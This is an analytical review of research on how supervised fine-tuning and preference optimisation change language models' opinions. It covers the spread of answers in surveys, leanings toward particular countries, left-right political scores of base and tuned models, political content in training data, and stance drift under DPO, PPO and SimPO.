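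Asking for a particular group's view did not restore the spread of answers. On 500 questions that divide the groups, the researchers told each model in three different ways which group to answer for and kept the best result for each question. The base model, davinci, scored 0.845 for conservatives and 0.828 for liberals, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 and 0.773. This may not mean that the base model has both sets of opinions available and the tuned one has lost some of them, because a base model that ignored the instruction and spread its answers widely would also score well. Tuning doesn't always lower these scores. AI21's rose from 0.840 to 0.852 for conservatives and from 0.829 to 0.838 for liberals.

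### Loss of spread in matched pairs

Open-weight models provide better evidence on the spread of answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some population does. They argue that pretraining should push a model toward this, because predicting text well requires giving each continuation roughly the probability it has among the people who write such text. Preference training doesn't have this goal, since a model can get its reward by always giving the same answer.

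To test this, they used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Each prompt began with three example questions, so that base models would reply with a letter. The researchers picked the example answers at random and averaged the results over five prompts. They then measured the entropy of the models' answers, this time without scaling it to a maximum of 1. They also measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and the human answers, which is zero for identical distributions and, unlike the OpinionQA score, ignores the order of the options.

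The last column of the table comes from a check on what causes the distance. The researchers took each model's probabilities for a question and reassigned them to the options at random. This keeps the spread of the probabilities the same but removes any connection to the content of the options.

| Base → tuned | Entropy | Distance from US answers | Distance after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
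| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |

Americans' answers have an entropy of 0.99. The base models' answers are all more spread out than that, and the tuned models' answers are all less spread out, except Alpaca's. No model's answers are close to the Americans'. The Japanese and American distributions are only 0.26 apart, so a Japanese sample would predict American opinion better than any of these models.

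A similar spread of answers also doesn't guarantee similar answers. The entropy of Gemma's tuned version (0.81) is closer to that of American respondents (0.99) than the base version's is (1.40), but the tuned version's answers are much further from theirs. A model that puts most of its probability on an option few people chose does worse than one that spreads its probability across the options.

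Reassigning the probabilities moves every model further from Americans' answers, so the original probabilities of both base and tuned models must reflect something about which answers people prefer. But the gap between base and tuned models hardly changes. For the two Llama 2 pairs and Gemma, tuning adds 0.13, 0.16 and 0.16 to the distance before reassignment, and 0.15, 0.16 and 0.16 after it. This suggests that the tuned models are further from Americans almost entirely because their probability is more concentrated, rather than because it falls on less popular answers. Sorensen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that spread explains some of the similarity and content may explain some too.

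Alpaca and Tulu started from the same base model, and both had only supervised fine-tuning. Tulu lost half of the base model's spread and Alpaca lost a sixth, so a large loss doesn't require preference optimisation, and its size depends on the training examples. Alpaca's training examples came from text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option in OpinionQA, yet Alpaca has the most spread of any tuned model in the table. Training on a model's written replies evidently doesn't transfer its tendency to concentrate probability on one answer letter.

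The researchers repeated the test with 120 items from a personality questionnaire and found the same pattern in the Llama and Gemma models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was an exception. Its answers were slightly more spread out than davinci-002's and closer to the human answers. The researchers advise caution here because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the two are base and tuned versions of the same model.

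Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that even tuned models have higher entropy than any human population in their comparisons. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they averaged over different orders of the options. That makes a model that always picks A look even-handed, although it has almost no entropy on any single prompt. The random examples in the Sorensen study cancel the influence of the examples but not a lasting preference for a letter, so some of the certainty that tuned models gain may be about a letter. Reassigning the probabilities made more than a little difference, so a letter preference can't explain all of that certainty unless people's favourite options also happened to be at that letter.

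Santurkar and colleagues reordered the options in OpinionQA using one random order per question instead of averaging over many orders. The scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the groups stayed largely the same. This result is stronger evidence for a change in the direction of the models' opinions after tuning than for any particular figure for their spread.

The loss of diversity looks different when models answer in free text. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) took questions on which sources conflict, sampled five responses to each from Llama 2 and its chat version, and labelled each response "yes", "no" or "both". Most of the base model's responses took one side, and the side varied from sample to sample. The chat model mostly answered "both", and did so consistently, so its samples had less entropy even though a single response contained more viewpoints. The paper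 calls including several viewpoints in one response Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinions. A multiple-choice survey can't measure this, because the model must put its probability on one letter even if it would have set out two positions in a paragraph.

### Whose country the answers resemble

OpinionQA covers only Americans. For other countries, the most detailed comparison of base and tuned models is *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). It uses the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that Pew and the World Values Survey asked in each of seven countries (the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia). The nine models all come from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, and include the intermediate versions after supervised fine-tuning where developers had released them. Every model received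 the same prompt, which ended with the start of an answer ("If I had to select one of the options...") so that the letter of an option would follow naturally.

For each model, the researchers subtracted its similarity to another country's answers from its similarity to American answers. A positive number means the model is closer to the United States. The subtraction removes any effect of less varied answers that is equal across countries, so it measures direction better than the raw scores do.

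Llama 2 was closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points, and closer to American than to Chinese opinion by 1.4. In Llama 2 Chat, these gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gaps between the United States and Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other tuned models showed similar trends, and all of them shifted from being closer to Nigerian opinion to being closer to American opinion.

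The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of existing leans becoming stronger. One of the questions asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Jordan, 86% say it is unacceptable, while Americans divide mainly between "not a moral issue" (47%) and "acceptable" (33%). If a base model leans slightly towards "not a moral issue" and tuning makes it nearly certain of that answer, the margin by which it matches Americans better than Jordanians grows, although its preferred answer is the same. As with the liberal shift in OpinionQA, part of the movement could be an existing lean that became stronger.

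The Sorensen study is a partial check, because it includes the same Llama 2 7B pair and reports distances from three countries. Tuning moved the model away from Americans by 0.13, from Germans by 0.11 and from Japanese by 0.10, so on those questions it did not favour the United States over either other country. This fits the finding that Germany's position barely changed, and it suggests that the United States gained relative to particular countries, such as Jordan and Nigeria, rather than the world in general.

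To test whether American developers and annotators pass on American opinions, Ryan and colleagues added two pairs from Chinese companies, Qwen1.5-7B from Alibaba and Yi-6B from 01.AI. With tuning, Qwen either stayed about as close to opinions in Jordan, China and Nigeria or moved away from them. Yi moved away from all three countries, including China, even though its tuning data included a dataset almost entirely in Chinese. The developer's nationality is evidently a poor guide to how tuning shifts a model's opinions, though two pairs are too few to show what matters instead.

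Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, where they studied a single tuned model from Anthropic. They say in a footnote that they also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. They give no figures, and varying the amount of RLHF isn't the same as comparing a tuned model with its base, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every developer's tuning shifts a model towards the United States. In agreement with the other studies, they note that RLHF models distribute probability less evenly over the options than pretrained models do.

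Results for opinions about countries may differ from results for opinions held by people in those countries. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best coffee, and wrote a template answer to each that could name any of 181 countries. They scored the answers with the reward model used to tune Starling, one of the nine models they studied. For the 21 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Gallup's 2017 ranking and 0.85 with its 2023 ranking.

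They then ranked the countries by the probability each language model assigned to the same sentences. Base and tuned models in the Llama family gave nearly the same ranking, as did those in the Mistral family. Starling's ranking had little in common with that of the reward model used to train it. The researchers conclude that a reward has no effect on opinions that never come up in training, so the tuned model keeps those of its base. That is plausible, but the measurement may exaggerate how much it keeps. A sentence about France is more probable than one about Turkmenistan partly because France appears in far more text, and there is no reason to expect tuning to change that.

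### Newer models

The matched pairs in these comparisons date from 2023 and early 2024. Surveys of newer models are consistent with the earlier results, but they cover only the tuned versions.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the answers of eight tuned models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries. On the OpinionQA score, DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). When asked in English, it was also closer to Germany than to China, where its developer is based. This order resembles what Ryan and colleagues found after tuning, but without results from DeepSeek's base model, we can't tell whether it came from tuning or from the pretraining text.

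These scores measure spread differently. Liu and colleagues asked each model to write out a percentage for every option, instead of reading the probabilities of the letters. A model that would always choose the same answer for itself can still report that opinion is divided. GPT-5's average score of 0.862, the highest of the eight, is therefore weak evidence of how varied its own answers would be.

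*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measures this more directly, using recent Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On a six-item psychological scale with five possible answers, responses had an average entropy of 1.24 bits when the prompt gave no persona, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32. About 60% of the responses were the midpoint, and the second and fourth options never appeared. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, added little variety. Conditioning on a profile from one questionnaire increased the entropy to 2.01 bits. Current models' default answers are thus still too narrow, but prompting can elicit much of the variety.

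Researchers who want to predict the opinions of real groups sometimes start from base models. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) used the base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 because earlier work had found them better at the task than instruction-tuned ones. Training them on the answer distributions of real survey respondents reduced the distance from human opinion on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method. Fine-tuning can therefore bring a model's answers closer to the spread of human opinion when the training data contain that spread. The data developers use to train assistants usually show one good answer, or the better of two, instead of a range of opinions.

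## What political-leaning tests show before and after tuning

Political-leaning tests score a model's answers on a left-right scale. Tuned models nearly always score left of centre, but researchers disagree about base models. Some have found them near the centre and concluded that tuning creates most of the lean. Others have found a left lean in base models and in the text those models learned from. These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a score near the centre can mean several things.

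### Eleven tests and a random answerer

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The tests included the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and US and UK quizzes that match people with parties. Every model took every test ten times, with randomly chosen neutral text before and after each question. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the allowed answers and, if it found no match, asked the question again, up to ten times.

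The conversational models scored left of centre on almost every test. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, where 0 is the centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, on which most of them scored as centrists, so the results also depend on the choice of test.

The base models scored close to the political centre, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those Rozado calculated for randomly chosen answers.

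The base models' neutral result in Rozado's tests is hard to interpret. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. GPT-3.5's labels for the responses it accepted were also doubtful. When Rozado labelled a sample himself, he agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of the conversational models' replies but only 56% of the base models'. Random labelling errors pull a score towards the centre, so a base model with a modest lean could look neutral. Rozado calls the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

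He also raises the possibility that the lean comes from the pretraining corpus but shows up only after fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning data contain no politics. That would explain a neutral base score, but his tests can't confirm this or rule it out.

Rozado did show that supervised fine-tuning can create a political lean. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning magazines and authors, plus synthetic answers, and another on about 32,000 passages from the right. Each copy's test results moved in the intended direction. He cautions that this doesn't mean developers do the same on purpose. They could introduce a lean by accident if they trained on ChatGPT's output, which was already left of centre, but he doubts that this could explain every model he tested.

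### Three models before and after tuning

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The 46 questions from 2022 cover subjects such as abortion, climate change, gun control, immigration and policing, and most ask whether the respondent supports or opposes a policy. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer.

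Principal component analysis put the models on the same scale as voters by finding the single axis along which respondents differ most. Negative scores are on the Democratic side, and people who call themselves strong Democrats average −3.06 on the 2022 questions. The Falcon and Qwen base models were within about a point of people who identify with neither party, while the Llama base model was at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. All three tuned versions were close to −2.75.

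| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 | Leftward shift, 2024 | Conservative answers in 2022, base → tuned | Variance of answers in 2022, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% → 20% | 0.97 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% → 17% | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% → 20% | 1.00 → 0.63 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it, and that the pretraining data is not its main source. They cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, as earlier evidence that RLHF changes the political stances a model expresses. Their conclusion fits Falcon and Qwen better than Llama. On the 2022 questions, the Llama base model's score was already more than 60% of its tuned version's score.

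The last column of the table shows inconsistency, which the researchers measure by scoring each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then taking the variance. The median voter has a variance of 0.79, weak partisans average 0.75 and strong partisans average 0.61. The base models are therefore about as inconsistent as ordinary voters or more so, and the tuned models are close to strong partisans. The researchers suggest that tuning organises a model's positions into a more coherent ideology.

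But this measure depends only on the share of conservative answers. If that share is p, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and falls as the split becomes more uneven. For Llama, 12 conservative answers out of 46 give a variance of 0.77, and 8 give 0.57. The fall in inconsistency is therefore the same leftward shift, expressed as a variance. It would be a separate finding only if the measure took into account which answers occur together.

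The counts allow a rough test for random answers. A model that answered 46 questions by coin toss would give 23 conservative answers on average, and nearly always between 16 and 30. Llama's base model gave 12, well below that range, so its lean before tuning is probably real. Qwen's base model gave about 21, which is consistent with coin tosses. So is Falcon's count of about 17 on the 41 questions it answered, where a coin would average 20.5. The table's 37% for Falcon seems to count its unanswered questions in the total.

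These two models still answered consistently, however. When the options were swapped, the base models' most frequent answers stayed the same for more than 85% of the questions, compared with about half for random answers. This doesn't show that the answers depended on the policy. A model that favours the word "Support" would also pass this check, and its score would depend on how many of the listed policies were conservative. A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, failed the check because it always chose the option listed first, and the researchers left it out.

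A tendency to agree with statements may also explain much of the result in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which gave 12 political science scales to the base and tuned versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reports that the tuned version was 11% more liberal on average, measured against the range of each scale. Most of that average comes from one scale, on sexism, which changed by 95%, while the other eleven changed by about 3% on average. The base model had strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale, such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and it scored 68 out of a possible 72 for right-wing authoritarianism. A model that agrees with most of what it reads could produce both results.

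When asked directly, the same base model gave answers slightly right of centre on ideology and slightly towards the Democrats on party, while the tuned version chose the midpoint on both. Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much tuning had changed their own answers, and the average estimate was also 11%. The researchers acknowledge that the models have no record of their own training, so this match adds no evidence.

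All these scores come from forced choices, and models lean less strongly in open conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that people had put to ChatGPT and sent them to five newer tuned models. Three judge models labelled the replies to 883 of the questions, and the majority label was "neutral" for 64% to 80% of replies, depending on the model. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones by 7 to 24 percentage points. The judges agreed only modestly, but the liberal lean matches the survey results in direction. A score near that of strong Democrats therefore describes how a model answers "support or oppose" questions, not how it usually replies in conversation.

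How liberal a model appears also depends on which models it is compared with. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most liberal models on the survey of voters, but one of the most conservative when the researchers asked 42 models to vote on bills from Congress.

### Political content in the training text

The first evidence that models' political leanings come from pretraining is in the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large random samples from the datasets behind three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, which they chose because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both unpolitical text and political text with no clear slant.

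| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

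Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by an average of 3.16 to 1. The ratio averages about 2.1 to 1 in the four datasets used to train base models and is considerably higher in the two used for tuning. Political documents make up a smaller share of the tuning data, about 2.5% compared with 5.4%, but the imbalance between left and right is greater.

The ratios depend on how the labelling models classify documents. On a test set of news articles, the models recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted the left. Their instructions also list "estate tax", the legal name of a US tax, as a left-leaning term, which could have had the opposite effect. Ceron and colleagues also checked documents from 94 large US news outlets in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied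 between 80% and 86% of these documents. This supports the direction of the imbalance, although 74 of the 94 outlets are classed as left-leaning.

The researchers then measured the models' own stances on eight policy issues, using 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversed version, paired each version with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers per combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The score for an issue runs from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support, and random answers average about 0. The negated and reversed versions offset much of a model's tendency to agree with any statement, but not all of it, because they are only two of the six versions.

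Under this more demanding test, base models did lean. OLMo 3's base version had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight issues. Its stances were weaker than the tuned versions' but in the same directions. For example, it leaned towards a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection, and against tighter limits on immigration. Falcon2 also had significant stances on six issues. Pythia had them on only four, and it leaned slightly towards tighter limits on immigration.

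To compare models with their data, Ceron and colleagues scored each dataset on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their total. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. On restricting immigration, 234 supported and 280 opposed, for a score of −0.09. Across the eight issues, the OLMo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those of Dolma 3, and the SFT version's correlated at 0.96 with those of its tuning data. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is largely in place before tuning begins.

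The correlation of 0.92 is limited evidence that the corpus shaped the model, because it rests on only eight issues. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four, so support in any left-leaning model will tend to correlate with support in any left-leaning corpus. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo's stances would match Falcon2's corpus almost as well as OLMo's own.

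A more one-sided corpus doesn't go with a more one-sided model either. The Pile has the highest left-to-right ratio of the pretraining corpora, but Pythia, the model trained on it, has the fewest clear stances, possibly because it gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are correlational and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, studied the same question using 32 US Supreme Court cases. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. In one case, 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states couldn't ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. The researchers collected 30 answers per case from each of eight models. They then searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case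 and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the Court's decision. They report that the models' opinions aligned closely with the corpora, but they found no strong alignment with the survey respondents.

We can learn little about base models from these results, because all eight models were tuned. Based on earlier work, Xu and colleagues assume that tuning changes opinions only slightly, and they report no significant correlation with the tuning data. Only the two OLMo models were definitely trained on the exact corpus the researchers searched. For the other open models, the corpora were approximations or unknown. The study shows that a tuned model's opinions can still resemble its pretraining text, but it can't show whether the model expressed them before tuning.

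### What a neutral base score can mean

Three models can all get an average score of zero on a ten-question political test while answering it in different ways. One answers at random, another takes a strongly left-wing position on five questions and a strongly right-wing position on the other five, and a third gives a moderate answer every time. Only the third is balanced in the sense most people mean.

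Rozado believes that his base models scored near the centre because their answers on opposite sides cancelled out, unlike those of a model he had fine-tuned to be moderate, whose individual answers were moderate. But random answers also cancel out, and his base models scored about the same as the random reference. To tell strong positions on both sides from random answers, one would have to compare a model's repeated answers to the same question. A model with strong positions would give the same answer each time, while a random one wouldn't.

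Mistral Large, one of the deployed models studied by Aldahoul and colleagues, had offsetting positions, with liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Such offsetting was limited across the survey results as a whole. About half of the models' positions on single issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

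The method can't show whether the base models hold strong positions, because it keeps only the most frequent answer and so scores a 51–49 preference the same as a 99–1 preference, as +1 or −1. The even splits of Falcon and Qwen could therefore come from strong positions that offset one another or from near-indifference on every question.

Ceron and colleagues can rule out more, because they reversed the wording, sampled many answers and reported each issue separately. Random answering is not a plausible explanation for the significant stances that OLMo 3 and Falcon2 had on some issues. Law and order is the best candidate for real balance. Most of the models had only a weak stance on it, and most of the datasets contained a fairly even mix of support and opposition. A base model that reproduced such a mix would score near zero because of the content rather than because it answered at random.

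The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of the lean. A model that drew its answers in the same proportions as the political documents in Dolma 3 would give a right-leaning answer 36% of the time. With OLMo 3's SFT data, the figure would be 14%. In the election survey, conservative answers made up 26% to 46% of the base models' answers and 17% to 20% of the tuned models'. These figures come from different models, and a document isn't an answer to a survey question, so the resemblance proves little. But it shows that a corpus with twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text is compatible with a base model that looks only mildly liberal, or nearly neutral on a noisy test.

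So the findings conflict only if a neutral score means the base model has no lean, which none of these studies establishes. The better tests suggest that some base models have a weak and uneven left lean, which becomes stronger after tuning. For Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5, tuning may have added nearly all of the lean or made an existing one detectable by the survey.

Text from earlier assistants may account for part of the lean in OLMo's base version. The keywords for political topics in Dolmino 3, its mid-training data, include "assistant", "harmful" and "tulu_v3", the name of a collection of instruction-tuning examples. Pythia is less likely to have been influenced by such text, since its training data, the Pile, dates from 2020. It had the weakest lean of the three base models, but it was also the worst at answering the questions.

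## Which stage of tuning moves expressed values

To find out which stage of tuning changes a model's opinions, researchers need checkpoints from between the base model and the finished assistant. Studies of Llama 3 and Qwen3, of OLMo 3 and of Google's Gemini that used such checkpoints all point to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as an important stage. They differ on preference optimisation. With standard data, it usually changed the Llama model less than SFT had, but in OLMo 3 it reversed part of SFT's effect.

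### Following a stance through training

Bhatia and colleagues tuned their own models so that they could save checkpoints during training. They fine-tuned each of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on either WildChat, which has replies from GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which has replies from text-davinci-003. They then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO.

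The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped them by meaning, and dropped those GPT-4o judged not to involve a dispute about values. They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, religion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times.

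GPT-4o then labelled each response as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers averaged the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels over all the responses on a topic, so a single response could count as 0.8 support and 0.2 neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000 responses, so the results don't depend much on the judge. They may depend on how the researchers named the topic. One topic is just "racism", and support for it rose by 0.13 when Llama 3 3B was trained on Alpaca. GPT-4o probably counted some condemnations of racism as support.

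Two measures summarise the changes. Drift magnitude is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start, so a rise from 40% to 55% support is a drift of 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A probability that hardly changes enters that interval almost immediately, so a low drift time indicates fast learning only when drift magnitude is large.

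### What SFT changed

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The first saved checkpoint was at 0.09, after about 64,000 examples, so the change may have been faster. For this model, 31 of the 33 drift times (11 topics with three stances each) were 0.09. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share on immigration, but it raised support by 0.15 and lowered opposition by the same amount.

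Both results resemble the mix of stances in the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues estimated this mix by searching each dataset for examples close in meaning to the test questions and having GPT-4o label their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% supported immigration. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to take a position on immigration, but the models learned the stances along with the format.

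In one pair of sample responses, the Qwen3 4B base model answered the question about closing the gates to immigrants with a clear "no" and listed the benefits of immigration. After SFT on WildChat, its answer began "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and gave arguments on both sides. The paper's opening example shows the opposite change, from a neutral answer to a supportive one.

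Base models often took sides on other topics too. SFT on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers on abortion by 0.73, so the base model's share was at most 0.27. SFT mostly taught this model to stop taking a side. However, the base models didn't quite answer like assistants. The Llama 3 8B base model gave a supportive answer about teaching gender identity in schools, then invited readers to leave a comment, as a blog post might.

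Neutral responses replaced support and opposition unevenly. On gender and LGBTQ+ rights, training on WildChat lowered Llama 3 3B's opposition by 0.28 but its support by only 0.02. On progressive economic and social policies, support fell by 0.38 and opposition by 0.28. A model can therefore become more neutral overall while its remaining opinions become more one-sided.

WildChat had a similar effect on Qwen3, raising the neutral share on immigration by 0.36 in the 4B model and 0.31 in the 8B model. Alpaca had less effect on these two models, raising support for immigration by 0.01 and 0.07. The published figures for Llama 3 8B are harder to trust because its drift times match those of the 3B model on at least 10 of the 11 topics, which suggests a copying error.

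### Preference pairs that agree on the issue

Bhatia and colleagues first tested preference optimisation on two popular public datasets. UltraFeedback contains responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. HH-RLHF contains pairs of responses labelled by which is more helpful or harmless. They used about 61,000 pairs from each and concluded that preference optimisation caused "minimal to no value drift".

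The table compares changes in the neutral share of Llama 3 3B during SFT on WildChat with the changes during later training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" is a fair description for abortion but not for climate change, where SimPO removed nearly all the neutrality that SFT had added and support for climate action rose by 0.27. All nine changes after SFT also moved away from neutral responses.

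Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to a small "value gap", their term for the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected responses. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same mix of stances, and the responses in a pair often differed only in style or tone. For example, if both responses to a question support immigration and the rater prefers the one with better examples, training on that pair teaches the model to give better examples, not to change its position.

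A small value gap doesn't rule out indirect effects. Raters who reward helpfulness may prefer a direct answer to one that begins with a disclaimer, and a model that learns to be direct will take sides more often. This could explain why the share of neutral answers fell in every case.

### Preference pairs that disagree

To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The support-aligned version of the dataset always labeled the supporting response as chosen and the opposing one as rejected, and the oppose-aligned version reversed these labels.

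The next table gives the results for Qwen3 4B after SFT on WildChat. The first number in each cell is the change in support after support-aligned training, and the second is the change in opposition after oppose-aligned training.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.00 / +0.01 | +0.85 / +0.62 | +0.28 / −0.01 |
| Economic and social policy | −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.75 / +0.23 | +0.21 / −0.01 |
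| Immigration | −0.04 / +0.01 | +0.56 / +0.16 | +0.07 / 0.00 |
| Climate change | +0.03 / +0.02 | +0.37 / +0.08 | +0.20 / −0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.05 | +0.16 / +0.50 | 0.00 / +0.02 |

DPO can change a model's stance when the preferred and rejected responses take different positions on the issue. On most topics, it had a larger effect towards support than towards opposition, but on the death penalty the larger effect was towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies stances already common in the SFT model. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which they say gives the strongest training signal when the SFT model already assigns the preferred response a high probability.

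The loss doesn't work that way. For one pair of responses it is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and

m = β · (log[p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)] − log[p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)])

Here p is the model in training and p_ref is the SFT model. In the gradient of the loss, each pair pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with weight β · σ(−m). When training starts, p equals p_ref, so m is 0 and every pair has weight β/2, no matter how probable the chosen response was.

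Training that raises the log-odds of two stances equally can still change their frequencies by different amounts. Suppose that training adds 3 to the log-odds of a stance. If the stance began at 30%, it rises to about 90%, a gain of 60 percentage points. If it began at 3%, it rises to 38%, a gain of 35 points. A stance that is already fairly common therefore gains more, at least until it approaches 100%.

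The content of the synthetic responses also matters. In a published sample on climate change, the "opposing" response recommends balanced measures that protect economic growth rather than rejecting climate action. This may be why oppose-aligned DPO on that topic moved Qwen3 4B more toward neutrality (+0.28) than toward opposition (+0.08).

For Llama 3 3B, the main text and the appendix report different effects of oppose-aligned DPO. The main text gives 0.46 as the change in support for immigration, which would mean that rewarding opposition made the model more supportive. In the appendix, opposition rises by 0.46 and support falls by 0.06, so the main text evidently attached the number to the wrong stance. Support-aligned training raised support by 0.53, so the effects of training in the two directions were nearly equal in size on this topic. The main text also says the model moved only partway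 towards opposition, but in the appendix, opposition to abortion rises by 0.90. That gives opposition at least 90% of the probability, which is the threshold for a dominant stance.

The paper's claim that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the SFT model is also doubtful, because it conflicts with DPO's objective. β scales DPO's gradients, but this probably can't explain the claim, because Adam, which the researchers used for SFT and PPO and which is standard for DPO, largely cancels constant scaling. The appendix plots the proportion of supportive responses at different values of β for one model and three topics but adds no explanation. The claim is not a reliable general rule about DPO.

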